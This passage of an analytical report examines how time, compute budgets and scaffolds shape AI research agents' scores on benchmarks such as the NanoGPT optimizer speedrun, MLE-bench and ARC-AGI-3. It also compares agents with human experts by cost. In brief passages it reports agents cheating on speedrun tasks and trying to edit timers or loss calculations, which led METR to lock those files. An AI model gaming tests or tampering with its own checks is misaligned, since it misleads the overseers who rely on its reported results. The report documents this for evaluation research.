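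Other differences between the runs probably matter less. During the experiment, Prime Intellect adjusted the software that launches and restarts agents, and says it saw no major effect. The models also have different knowledge cutoffs, so some were trained on recent optimizer papers that others weren't.

### What the better runs did with the time

Almost every model found the same successful ideas: rescaling the updates more cleverly, limiting how large or small weights and updates could become, keeping the learning rate high for longer, and averaging the weights near the end of training. The models differed in how they ran their experiments.

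The weaker models abandoned a whole family of ideas after one disappointing training run, or took a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice discarded row normalization, which evens out the sizes of the rows in a matrix, because of scaling bugs it had introduced. Weaker models also discarded gains that were too small to set a record alone but might have done so together.

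The stronger models tested borderline results on three seeds and ran eight only when their noise estimate justified it. After each new improvement, they removed the older parts of the recipe one at a time to see which still helped. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms that had produced its previous record, because a new normalization had made them useless. Opus 5 set a record by retuning β2, which controls how much weight an optimizer gives to older gradients, for a changed recipe. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that each did harm alone but helped together. Fable 5 gained 31 steps from one late retest.

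These habits help explain why extra days helped some models a lot and others very little. A failed experiment shows only that an idea didn't work with the recipe the agent was using. When the recipe changes, failed ideas become worth retrying, so an agent with good notes may have more to try on the fourth day than on the first, while an agent that permanently rules out failed ideas will run out of things to try.

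Runs in which the agent measured the seed noise itself also cluster at the top of the results. Prime Intellect's rulebook gave the agents an estimate of this noise that was slightly too large, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agent took its own measurement instead of trusting the estimate. In 42 runs, the agent also discovered that the loss changes a little between runs even with the same recipe and the same seed, because GPUs don't always do their arithmetic in the same order. Prime Intellect had deliberately left this out of the rulebook.

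The second discovery is that training two recipes with the same seed lets an agent detect smaller improvements with the same amount of compute. With different seeds, the noise in the difference between the recipes is σ√2, or about 0.0018 if σ is 0.0013. With the same seed, most of the seed's effect cancels, as long as a seed that helps one recipe also helps the other, leaving only the much smaller hardware noise. Several models redesigned their whole screening procedure around using the same seed.

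Some agents saved GPU time by first studying a mechanism in a small simulation. Kimi K3, for example, retuned Muon's Newton–Schulz iteration. The standard version left the update's singular values between about 0.68 and 1.13, while K3's version brought them within 0.001 of the intended 1. In real training, K3's version did slightly worse, with a loss of 3.28895 against 3.28684, and K3 went back to the standard one. Unless both runs shared a seed, noise alone would produce a difference of about this size. The result still suggests that more exact orthogonalization brings no large benefit, which the simulation could not have shown.

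The number of experiments a model ran explains little about how much of the gap it closed. GPT-5.6 Sol ran the most, 963, and closed 36%, while Opus 5 ran 292 and closed 54%. Muse Spark 1.1 ran 489 and closed 8%. Fable 5 and Opus 5 led whether Prime Intellect compared the models at equal hours, equal numbers of experiments or equal output tokens.

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the extra days didn't change that. Prime Intellect can't tell whether the contest or the models are responsible. It also gave a few agents a tool for searching papers, and found the models slightly more creative without it. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports a similar result on 25 scientific problems. Four agents built on models from early 2026 had eight H200s for 12 hours on each problem. Having plenty of compute has so far helped agents make better use of known ideas, but they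 mostly drew on one shared set of standard engineering techniques and rarely used ideas specific to the problem.

### The size of the AI companies' own tests

Before releasing a model, AI companies test whether it could automate research. The tests whose set-up is public are much smaller. Prime Intellect says that Anthropic's automated test has the agent optimize a model on a CPU node, a server with ordinary processors, and that OpenAI's test is the NanoGPT speedrun on a single H100 GPU for less than a day.

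OpenAI confirms the single H100 in its system card for GPT-5.6, the report on abilities and risks that it published with the model. The agent has to reach a target quality in the shortest training time, and its score is the fraction of the baseline's time that it saves:

score = (t_baseline − t_trial) / t_baseline, kept between 0 and 1.

The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means it takes about 28% of the baseline's time and is 3.6 times as fast. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did substantially better than GPT-5.5, but it warns that such a small task can't demonstrate the ability to design and run pre-training at the scale of its best models. OpenAI also used a reduced version of PostTrainBench, with the time limit cut from ten hours to five, and observed that the models often fell back on a narrow set of strategies. The shorter limit may encourage this by leaving no time to recover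 if an unfamiliar approach fails.

On Prime Intellect's version of the speedrun, GPT-5.6 Sol had closed 19% of the gap after one day with eight GPUs and 36% after six days. The two versions score different things, so one result can't be converted into the other. But a single GPU for less than a day allows little of the retesting that separated the better runs from the rest. Fable 5 averaged about 93 experiments a day on eight GPUs, so at the same rate per GPU it would run about a dozen a day on one.

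This probably undermines the companies' conclusions less than it seems to. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judges the model to be far from substituting for its research scientists and engineers, and it also bases that judgement on internal measures of how fast development is going and on outside testing. The outside testing was limited too. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks, one of them a "Budget NanoGPT Speedrun" with extra constraints, although in a separate experiment it gave agents up to five days on the speedrun. A high score on a small test would still be a useful warning, but a low score is weak reassurance because it could be due to either the model's ability or the limit on time or compute.

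Agents can score low even with several days on good hardware. Intology's NanoGPT-Bench, which Prime Intellect cites, gives agents about 2.7 days on eight H100s without internet access. The agents recovered less than 10% of the progress that people had made in five months.

Cost is the obvious reason for keeping tests small. *Athanor* (2026) describes a four-day campaign of post-training research by agents that took 3,086 GPU-hours and cost about $11,800 at rental prices. The agents' model calls made up 9% of that cost. Fable 5's run on the speedrun took about 1,670 GPU-hours if it kept its eight GPUs throughout. The tasks planned for the OpenRSI Index, a benchmark at an early stage of development, need between 5,815 and 20,864 H100-hours per run. At Athanor's price of $3.49 per GPU-hour, one run of the largest task would cost about $73,000, and measuring the noise would require repeat runs.

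### A larger wallet in the same 12 hours

Prime Intellect's agents got more time and compute together, so their results can't separate the effects of the two. FrontierML, which the company Induction Labs published in October 2026, keeps the time fixed. Each agent works for 12 hours on a machine without GPUs and has $10, $50 or $200 to spend on outside compute and data. There are 21 tasks in six areas, and the final score comes from test data that the agent never sees.

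With the smallest wallet, Claude Opus 5.5 reached a score of 45.4, as EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) reports. Its score rose to 52.4 when it had $50 to spend and to 58.8 when it had $200. Kimi K3.1 Pro rose only from 25.5 with $10 to 29.6 with $200. (Synthetic Sciences has a different benchmark with the same name, which Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes. It has 25 challenges and supplies H100s directly.)

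Opus 5.5 gained about 3.0 points per doubling of the budget between $10 and $50 and about 3.2 between $50 and $200, so there was no sign of a ceiling at $200. Kimi K3.1 Pro gained about 0.9 points per doubling. The gap between the two models therefore grew from 20 points at $10 to 29 at $200.

A larger budget didn't make up for a weaker model, at least in this range. Kimi K3.1 Pro with $200 scored far below Opus 5.5 with $10. The test also covers more than algorithmic research. In 28% of runs, agents trained a model from scratch or added newly trained components to an existing one. In many of the others, they may have spent the money running or adapting existing models, which is sensible engineering but doesn't produce a new learning method.

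### Where a larger budget bought little

In some tests extra budget has made almost no difference, for reasons that vary. Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, designed a cheap task with a budget that they could vary over a wide range. A judge model scores poems against a hidden list of criteria, such as features of Milton's style. The agent writes instructions for a second model, which writes the poems, and sees the judge's scores. Each scored poem uses up one "label" from the budget. At the end, the agent submits its best instructions, and the judge scores poems on new topics. The result is

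Ŝ = (S − S_blind) / (S_visible − S_blind),

where S is the judge's average score, S_blind is the score without any guidance and S_visible is the score of instructions written with the criteria in view. An agent that learns nothing gets 0, and one that does as well as if it had read the criteria gets 1.

Girit and colleagues tested four models against five judges, three times each. Average scores rose smoothly with the number of labels. Fable 5 scored highest of the four with small label budgets, but it didn't improve at the largest budget and ended up with about the same score as Opus 4.6, a much older model. The models also tended to leave labels unused.

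In one run, Fable 5 had 1,000 labels to learn the preferences of the Milton judge, the hardest of the five. Its first, generic instructions scored 3.3. By its 19th batch, after 212 labels, it had reached 6.5, and the last seven batches averaged 6.3. It stopped after 478 labels, having closed 91% of the gap. Stopping there was reasonable, since the remaining 9% was small compared with the variation between batches. A larger budget couldn't have helped much, because the agent left more than half of its labels unused. In the optimizer speedrun, by contrast, even the best agent had closed less than half of the gap after a day.

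*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) tested whether better hardware would improve whole research papers written by agents. The agents chose a question in a given field of computer science, ran experiments and wrote the paper. Three language-model reviewers with access to the code and logs then graded the result on a ten-point scale. For the eight fields that needed GPUs, the team reran Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on H100s instead of an older, slower A6000. The average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck was the agent's experimental design rather than compute.

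Their evidence for the second half of that claim is thin. Each type of hardware had only 24 papers, so the drop could easily be noise. They matched the budget to the original runs, so they tested faster chips, not longer runs. They also describe the new hardware as a single H100 in one passage and as eight H100s in another.

The diagnosis of poor design has better support. By the team's count, 42% of Codex's papers in the GPU fields were underpowered, meaning they rested on too few experiments, such as a single small dataset or one seed where several were needed. Faster hardware reduces the time it takes to run extra seeds, but the agent still has to decide to run them. Among the three agents in the study, Claude Code spent the longest on each paper (13.0 hours on average) and had the smallest share of underpowered papers (26%), while Kimi Code spent the least time (4.1 hours) and had the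 largest share (82%). A comparison of three agents is only weak evidence, but it fits the idea that rigorous work takes time and that some agents stop before they have done it.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a set of long command-line tasks, shows how expensive failing runs can become. Depending on the model, between 83% and 99% of the money went to tasks that the model never solved. The first hour accounted for 18% of spending and 58% of solved tasks, while the third accounted for 51% of spending and 21% of solved tasks. A dollar therefore bought about eight times as many solutions in the first hour as in the third. Part of the reason is that the scaffold resends the whole history of the run to the model at every step, so each step costs more than the last.

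### Which tasks reward a longer run

Longer runs seem to help most when each experiment returns a precise score, small improvements add up, and the best result so far is well short of what is possible. The optimizer speedrun has all three features. An agent can find five changes that each save 20 steps, keep them all, and tell within a few training runs whether a sixth gain is real.

Data-science contests show a similar pattern. *ScienceFlow* (2026) describes an agent that reached medal standard on 35 of the 75 tasks in MLE-bench within four hours and on 54 by the end. A four-hour test would therefore have missed more than a third of its successes. Each task counts as a success if any of three runs reached the standard, so both figures are somewhat higher than single runs would be expected to give.

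Command-line tasks with a pass/fail verdict give an agent less feedback, and an agent that has misunderstood the problem can work for hours without finding out. Writing a research paper provides even less, because there is no score during the work. The agent has to recognize for itself when its experiment is too small, and extra hours help only if it does. The open-ended part of algorithmic research, choosing a question and judging the evidence, is more like writing a paper than like the speedrun, so the large gains from longer runs on the speedrun may not carry over to it.

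Even on a suitable task, an agent has to turn its budget into useful experiments. Muse Spark 1.1 gained eight steps on the speedrun in the 2.7 days after its first. *ComputeWise* (2026) measured how agents use GPU time, using a simulated GPU and nine tasks based on real recordings. Over 148 runs, 52% of the time went to work needed for the answer, 22% went to unnecessary work, and the GPU was idle for 26%. These figures exaggerate the problem because the researchers kept only tasks on which waste had persisted. Much of the idle time is also avoidable. In the Athanor campaign, whose system runs the agents' experiments for them, GPUs waiting for an agent accounted for less than 1% of the GPU-hours.

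Plotting the score against the budget shows whether the limit matters. If the curve has gone flat, as it did for Fable 5 on the poetry task, a longer run would probably add little. If it is still rising at the limit, as it was for Opus 5.5 at $200, the score is a lower bound on what that agent could do with a larger budget. Most published results give a single score at a single budget, which isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

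## How the scaffold changes the result

Extra days help an agent only if it can still use what it learned on earlier days. A language model retains nothing between calls, so at every step the scaffold has to build a new prompt from the task, the rules and whatever it has saved of the earlier work. Two agents with the same model, task and budget but different scaffolds can therefore get very different results.

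### What happens at each step

In most scaffolds, the model answers the prompt with a tool call, such as a command that starts a training run. The scaffold runs the tool, adds the output to the history and calls the model again. Many models also write private reasoning before each answer, and the scaffold either keeps it in the history or throws it away.

Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can read at once, and training logs fill it quickly. The simplest remedy is truncation, which deletes the oldest messages, including the record of what failed early on. Another is compaction, in which the model summarizes the history and continues from the summary, which loses detail. The agent can also keep notes in files, but these help only if it writes down the right things and rereads them.

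Scaffolds also differ in how the agent launches and records experiments. Prime Intellect's own scaffold, prime-agent, keeps a Python session open for the whole run, so any function the agent writes stays available. On the optimizer speedrun, Kimi K3 used the session to write functions that produced variants of the optimizer, trained them, compared their loss curves and restored the clean code.

Some scaffolds let the agent call subagents, which are separate model sessions with their own context windows. In one prime-agent run, the agent asked several subagents for ideas and later noticed that its code had changed unexpectedly. It suspected that a subagent had edited the shared folder, and from then on told its subagents only to analyse, not to edit files or launch runs.

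Agents often stop long before the budget runs out. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) told agents to improve their scores for a full 24 hours, but agents in two general-purpose scaffolds, MLAB and OpenHands, sometimes quit within minutes. A third scaffold, Weco's AIDE, kept prompting the model to improve until the time ran out or the model had produced 500 programs. Such prompts have a drawback, since the cheating on the CIFAR speedrun often began after one of them.

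### A single loop and a tree search

In a single tool-using loop, the model decides what to do next. Autoresearch is such a loop with a greedy search, which always builds on the best program so far and never keeps a worse one, even if it might lead to a better program later.

AIDE searches a tree in which each node is a complete program. The scaffold gives the model one job at a time: drafting a new program, debugging one that crashed, or improving one that works. A separate model call extracts the score from each program's output. The scaffold then uses a search rule to choose which program to work on next. A simple rule is to always pick the highest-scoring program, which makes the search nearly as greedy as autoresearch. Other rules continue the search on several branches.

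*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six scaffolds, all using GPT-5.4, on 18 machine-learning research tasks. Each scaffold had three runs per task, with 100 experiments per run. Autoresearch beat the baseline by 0.192 on average, where 1 is the full range of a task's metric. The AI Scientist v2, the most elaborate tree search in the group, gained 0.193, while another tree search, AIRA, tied for last with 0.132.

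Two tasks account for about 80% of the gap between autoresearch and AIRA. Autoresearch scored 0.575 on a privacy task and AIRA scored 0.011. On a continual-learning task, autoresearch scored 0.375 and AIRA scored 0.072. A different choice of tasks could easily have changed the ranking.

Zou and colleagues think that greedy search works well when small changes often help, and stalls when most changes fail. On one representation-learning task, autoresearch gained only 0.003, against 0.113 for The AI Scientist v2. They then built a scaffold that starts greedily and branches out when progress stops, and it scored 0.208. Their explanation is plausible, but they tested the new scaffold on the same 18 tasks whose results had led them to design it. To isolate the search strategy, they also replaced each scaffold's own code editor with the same basic one, so the near-tie between autoresearch and The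 AI Scientist v2 is weak evidence of how the complete systems compare.

### AIDE2, a search over scaffolds

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Weco applied tree search to the scaffold itself. In the inner loop of their system, AIDE2, a research agent improves programs on set tasks. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the inner agent's code. One step of the outer loop works like this:

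1. The outer agent reads the earlier versions of the scaffold and their grades, and rewrites the best version.
2. The new version works on a fixed set of tasks, with a fixed dollar budget for each, and sees only public scores.
3. The system scores its final programs on private data and averages the results: g = (1/T) Σ r_t, where T is the number of tasks and r_t is the private score on task t.
4. If g beats the best grade so far, the new version becomes the one to rewrite next.

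The inner agent always ran on Gemini 3 Flash and the outer agent on Claude Opus 4.7, so only the scaffold changed. In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites of the scaffold. The system accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production scaffold, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749.

The final grade is probably too high, because it is the highest of many noisy grades. One rewrite also fixed a scoring script that had marked every test case as failed whenever one failed, which may have raised the grade without making the agent better at research. Results on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection are better evidence.

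| Benchmark | Starting scaffold | Final AIDE2 scaffold | Weco's production scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest performance) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-bench, easier tasks (percentile) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
| FML-bench (improvement over baseline) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |

The final scaffold beat the starting one on all four benchmarks. Its lead over the production scaffold is clear only on ALE-Bench. On MLE-bench and FML-bench the lead is about the size of the noise, and WeatherBench 2 is only one task with three runs per scaffold.

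Much of the improvement probably came from better use of the context window. The starting scaffold put every earlier program and its output into most prompts, while the final scaffold used a short summary. By the end of a run, the final scaffold's prompts were about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-bench. It also showed the model up to three recent error messages if at least 15% of the programs in a run had bugs.

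The final scaffold also searches less greedily. It chooses among five general strategies, such as a conservative edit or an aggressive rewrite, mostly with a rule known as UCB1. In its standard form, the rule picks the strategy with the highest value of

x̄_i + √(2 ln N / n_i),

where x̄_i is strategy i's average score so far, n_i is how often the agent has tried it and N is the total number of tries. The second term is large for neglected strategies, so the agent keeps returning to them.

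Agents also cheated less with the final scaffold. Srikanth and colleagues had agents speed up small GPU programs, then checked whether each speedup persisted in a real training run. The share of cases in which most of the gain vanished or the program crashed fell from 55% to 32% with the final scaffold, compared with 39% for the production scaffold. With only 38 cases, the final and production scaffolds differ by three cases.

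These results don't show that the improvement compounds. For it to compound, a better research agent would also have to be better at improving scaffolds. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by using an improved agent to control the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps. It reached an average grade of 0.780, while the production agent reached 0.782 from the same starting point.

### MLE-bench, then and now

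MLE-bench, a set of 75 competitions from the data-science site Kaggle, was an early test of how much the scaffold matters. Its main score is the share of attempts that would have won a medal. GPT-4o scored 8.7% with AIDE, 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB. Early stopping explains some of the difference. MLAB also often filled its context window by opening files thousands of lines long.

More attempts helped about as much as a better model. If an agent wins a medal in c of n runs at a competition, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

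pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. A competition won in 2 of 16 runs counts as 12.5% for one attempt and 77% for eight. OpenAI's o1-preview went from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. GPT-4o needed six attempts to match o1-preview's single-attempt score.

These figures hold only if someone can tell which attempt was good, and AIDE couldn't always do that. When Chan and colleagues let GPT-4o run for 100 hours, its medal rate rose to 11.8%, but the medal count sometimes fell during the run because AIDE had replaced a medal-winning program with a worse one.

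Scores have since risen a great deal. As of April 2026, Disarray led the leaderboard for OpenAI's *MLE-bench* with 77.8%. It combines four models from three companies, and its developers acknowledge using leaked test labels. In one competition, for example, a data field reveals the answer. The best entries without such an acknowledgment scored 61.3%. OpenAI plans a corrected second version of the benchmark.

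The leaderboard also has several pairs of entries with the same main model and the same time limit:

| Main model | Hours | Lower-scoring scaffold | Higher-scoring scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 24 | AIDE, 17.1% | R&D-Agent, 22.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | ML-Master, 29.3% | InternAgent, 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | Famou-Agent, 43.6% | Famou-Agent 2.0, 59.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | Leeroo, 50.7% | PiEvolve, 61.3% |

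Famou-Agent gained 16 points in less than three months with the same model. Its new version, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat Leeroo, which used the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Leeroo and PiEvolve also use GPT-5 for some components. But the developers had plenty of time to tune their scaffolds on these same public competitions, so some of the gains may not carry over to other tasks.

### Kimi K3 and the puzzle games

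Prime Intellect ran Kimi K3 on the optimizer speedrun in two scaffolds. The model closed 45.8% of the gap to the human record in kimi-code, which is made by the model's developer, and 52.2% in prime-agent. The difference is 44 steps, while repeat runs usually differ by 54 steps after a day. Prime-agent also reached its result sooner, in 3.6 days instead of 5.1, but the comparison can't show that either scaffold is better.

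The effect is much larger on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at first because the official scaffold threw away its private reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deletion, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

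OpenAI has an interest in a high score, but ARC Prize, which owns the benchmark, later found a similar effect with a newer model. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold, where it could carry forward only its own notes. It scored 98.6% in a scaffold with retained reasoning and compaction, at about two-thirds of the cost. At the low reasoning setting, it scored 17.5% in the standard scaffold and 98.0% in the other. To play well, the model mostly needed to remember what it had already worked out, but the standard results alone would suggest that it needed a lot of reasoning.

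ARC-AGI-3 isn't a research task, but research runs also depend on the agent remembering earlier results. This problem shouldn't have affected GPT-5.6 Sol on the optimizer speedrun, because it ran in Codex, which already uses both settings.

### What a low or high score can mean

A score measures a model and its scaffold together. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out, which is known as the elicitation problem. Choosing the most sophisticated scaffold doesn't necessarily solve it. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), a Qwen model solved 18 of 100 new puzzles in the prime-agent scaffold and 31 in a plain loop with no memory. After training that included practice with prime-agent, it solved 47 to 52.

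A high score can be misleading too, because the scaffold may contain its designer's insight into the task. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) describes an extreme case from a test with simulated household chores. An automatic search for a better scaffold produced a program with a built-in table of likely locations for 47 kinds of object and fixed recipes for heating, cooling and cleaning them. The program never called the language model, so its score didn't measure the model's ability.

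AIDE's designers built it for Kaggle competitions, so some of the advantage it gives GPT-4o comes from their knowledge of how to win them. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) argues that gains from such scaffolds depend on the particular design rather than on the model's reasoning, and that developers should train the model instead. The AIDE2 results are evidence against the strongest version of this view. On ALE-Bench, its final scaffold improved the scores of all three models that Srikanth and colleagues tried, although the search that produced it had used only one of them.

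In that comparison, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 in the final scaffold, while the much stronger Fable 5 scored 1,796 in the starting scaffold. Each run had a $20 budget, which buys far more calls to Gemini 3 Flash than to Fable 5. Across the three models, 48 of the 300 runs in the starting scaffold also ended early because the history outgrew the context window. On MLE-bench, the final scaffold made no detectable difference to Fable 5's performance.

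Whether agents can automate research depends partly on how often people have to design the scaffold. If people build one general scaffold and reuse it on every problem, the claim that agents do the research largely holds, but if people have to redesign it for each new problem, they are still doing part of the research. Agents can't yet do this redesign reliably. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026), models wrote their own scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3 and revised them twice. Scores ranged from zero to nearly perfect across 27 attempts, and gains were larger on the practice games than on new ones.

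### What testers can do

Testers can run each model in more than one scaffold, including the one its developer built for it. A simple, shared scaffold is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while the developer's scaffold better shows what a model can do in practice. ARC Prize now reports results from both. According to the news site The Decoder, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepts general-purpose settings that are open to every user, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. A MINT Lab digest reports that he rules out scaffolds custom-made for the benchmark.

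Changing the scaffold can also show that a weakness isn't specific to one set-up. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated their open-ended research test with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, nearly all the earlier failures recurred.

Trying several scaffolds and reporting only the best one raises the problem of selection from noise again. Suppose a tester runs a model once in each of four equally good scaffolds. If the results varied as much as Prime Intellect's did after a day on the speedrun, the best of the four would look about 49 steps better than average, which is more than the difference between Kimi K3's two results. The tester should therefore choose the scaffold on practice tasks and then measure it in new runs. MLE-bench sets aside seven extra competitions for this kind of development.

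Reading the logs is an easy way to find elicitation failures. In one MLE-bench experiment, a second GPU barely changed GPT-4o's results, and Chan and colleagues found no attempt to use it in the logs they checked. Logs also show when runs stopped early or lost their history, which testers can often fix without helping the agent with the research.

Chan and colleagues ask developers to report the model, scaffold, hardware, running time and internet access, and whether the prompts contained any part of a solution. OpenAI also recommends at least three runs per competition. These recommendations don't cover elicitation effort: how many scaffolds and prompts the testers tried, on which tasks, and how long they spent on them. Without this information, a low score is hard to interpret. A score that stays low after weeks of work with several scaffolds is fairly good evidence of a limit in the model,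 but a low score from a single generic scaffold could have many other causes.

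## Comparing agents with people at equal cost

In comparisons of agents with people, each side's budget matters as much as the scaffold. Human results often took far more time or money than the agents had. OpenAI's PaperBench tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. People with PhDs scored about twice as high as the best agent, but they had four times as long. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* gives this example and finds a larger mismatch on PostTrainBench, where agents spend orders of magnitude less on tokens than the developers spent on the official models.

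### RE-Bench and the crossing curves

RE-Bench, which METR published in November 2024, compared agents with human experts at several time budgets. Wijk, Lin and colleagues set seven research-engineering tasks, such as making a fine-tuning script run faster, and 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. The starting code scored 0 and a strong reference solution scored 1. With two hours per task, the best agents of the time scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours split across several attempts, counting only the best attempt, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

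Those agents ran on models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, so their scores are out of date. But in 2026, METR still described agents as ahead of people at low budgets and behind them at high ones.

Comparing agents with experts by hours is awkward, though, because an hour of an expert's time costs a very different amount from an hour of an agent's. RE-Bench also plotted scores against cost, but it left out the computing cost of experiments, which can be most of the cost of using an agent for algorithmic research.

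### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed measuring an agent's expenditure horizon on a problem, which is the dollar budget at which the agent and people achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people at smaller budgets and less at larger ones. To find the horizon, testers need to plot improvement against spending for the agent and for people, with both starting from the same code.

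Suppose that x dollars of human labour bring an improvement of x/2,500 percent, and that x dollars spent on an agent bring 0.02√x percent.

| Spending | Gain from people | Gain from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.04% | 0.20% |
| $625 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| $2,500 | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| $10,000 | 4.00% | 2.00% |

The curves cross where x/2,500 = 0.02√x, which gives √x = 50 and x = 2,500. The expenditure horizon is therefore $2,500, and each side has gained 1% at that cost.

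A sensible buyer would switch to people well before that point, once the next dollar would gain more if spent on human labour. The agent's marginal return is the slope of its curve, 0.01/√x percent per dollar, while the human return is constant at 1/2,500 percent per dollar. The two are equal at x = $625. By then the agent has gained 0.5%, which would have cost $1,250 in human labour, a saving of $625. Someone with $2,500 to spend could put $625 into the agent and $1,875 into people and gain 0.5% + 0.75% = 1.25%, more than either would achieve alone.

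METR calls the $625 the cost saving, and acknowledges that it reflects an agent's economic value somewhat better than the horizon does. METR reports the horizon because it is easier to explain and to estimate from noisy data.

### Why a second run doesn't double the gain

If an agent beats people at $1,000, it seems that running it twice should give twice the benefit. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why it may not. They compare the possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, but an agent can reach only the lower part of the tree, which holds a share λ of them. For each dollar, people find unpicked apples at a rate r_H and the agent at a rate r_A. After spending x_H on people and x_A on the agent, the share of apples left is

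λe^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H·x_H).

The λ term counts the easy improvements, which both agents and people find, and the rest of the formula counts the hard ones, which only people can find. An agent working alone can never find more than a fraction λ of all improvements, however much it spends, and a second run searches among improvements that the first has already found.

If an agent can reach half of the apples and finds them ten times as fast per dollar as people, the best plan is to pay the agent until it has picked eight-ninths of the apples it can reach, or 44% of all the apples, and then switch to people. People would have needed about 2.7 times as much money to pick the same number. In this model, each dollar spent on people removes the same fraction of the remaining apples after the agent's work as before it. Adding the two gains in the $2,500 example assumes this.

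The model also implies that an agent's horizon depends on what earlier agents have done to the code. People make easy and hard improvements alike, so their past work doesn't change the mix that remains, but an earlier agent leaves mostly improvements that the next agent can't make.

The history of the NanoGPT speedrun gives some support to the idea that agents pick low-hanging fruit. In April 2026, METR (2026) classified 77 records by how non-obvious the idea was and where it came from. Four records credit an AI system alongside a person, and none of them contains a deep idea. But they look much like recent human records, and four cases are too few to show that agents' ideas are shallower than people's. One of the systems, Station, also found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which no human contestant had noticed. The improvements an agent can find may not be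 the ones that look easy to a person.

Shallow ideas also contribute a lot to the speedup in this contest. By METR's count, shallow and moderate changes made training about 21 times as fast, and deeper ideas supplied the remaining factor of about 1.5, for a total speedup of 31 times. However, the contest doesn't measure how useful an idea is elsewhere, and Muon's main value turned out to be in much larger models.

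Cunningham and Shetty don't account for the possibility that a human discovery can open up new improvements for agents, or that in practice scarce computing power, rather than thinking, may limit experiments. Their estimate of what agents could add to a well-optimized algorithm in March 2026 also varies, from about a week of professional work in one passage to about a month in another.

### What one percent costs people

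METR tried to replace such guesses with a measurement on the NanoGPT speedrun, starting with the human curve. It interviewed two contestants who had set 25 of the 82 records up to April 2026 and asked in detail about six of those records. The six took about 142 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed, and together gave a 9.8% improvement, or roughly 14 hours per 1%.

The time taken per 1% gain varied widely around the average. One record took 5 hours and gained 1.3%, while another took 16 hours and gained 0.3%, or about 14 times as many hours per 1%.

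METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind every record from the code changes and the discussion around them, which gave about 10 hours per 1%. On the six records from the interviews, the model's estimates were 37% lower than the contestants' own, partly because failed experiments leave little trace in the final code. METR therefore multiplied the model's estimates by 1.58, which gives about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500.

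The price seems to have stayed about the same while the record fell from three minutes to one and a half. METR found this surprising, since the remaining ideas should get harder to find, but a steady price justifies drawing the human curve as a straight line over a short range.

### Six agents from record 78

For the agents' curves, METR started six models from record 78, set in March 2026 at 85.56 seconds. Each agent had access to 32 H100s and could spend up to $10,000 on model calls and GPU time over five days. If an agent declared itself finished too early, the scaffold prompted it to continue. METR kept the timer and the loss calculation in files that the agents couldn't edit, because agents had tried to cheat on earlier versions of the task. After the runs, METR did at least 40 more timings of every program that agents claimed as progress.

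GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 produced final programs that were no faster than the baseline, so their horizons were $0. Their scores rose during the runs only because picking the best of many noisy results raises the score even when the code hasn't improved. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 made the code about 1% faster, for a horizon of $2,300, and Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster, for a horizon of $3,300.

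Opus 4.8 therefore saved about 1.3 seconds, most of it early in the run. After spending $3,300, it had gained about 1.3%, the same as people would have gained for that money. The rest of its budget added only about 0.2 percentage points. At METR's rate, people with $10,000 would have gained 4%.

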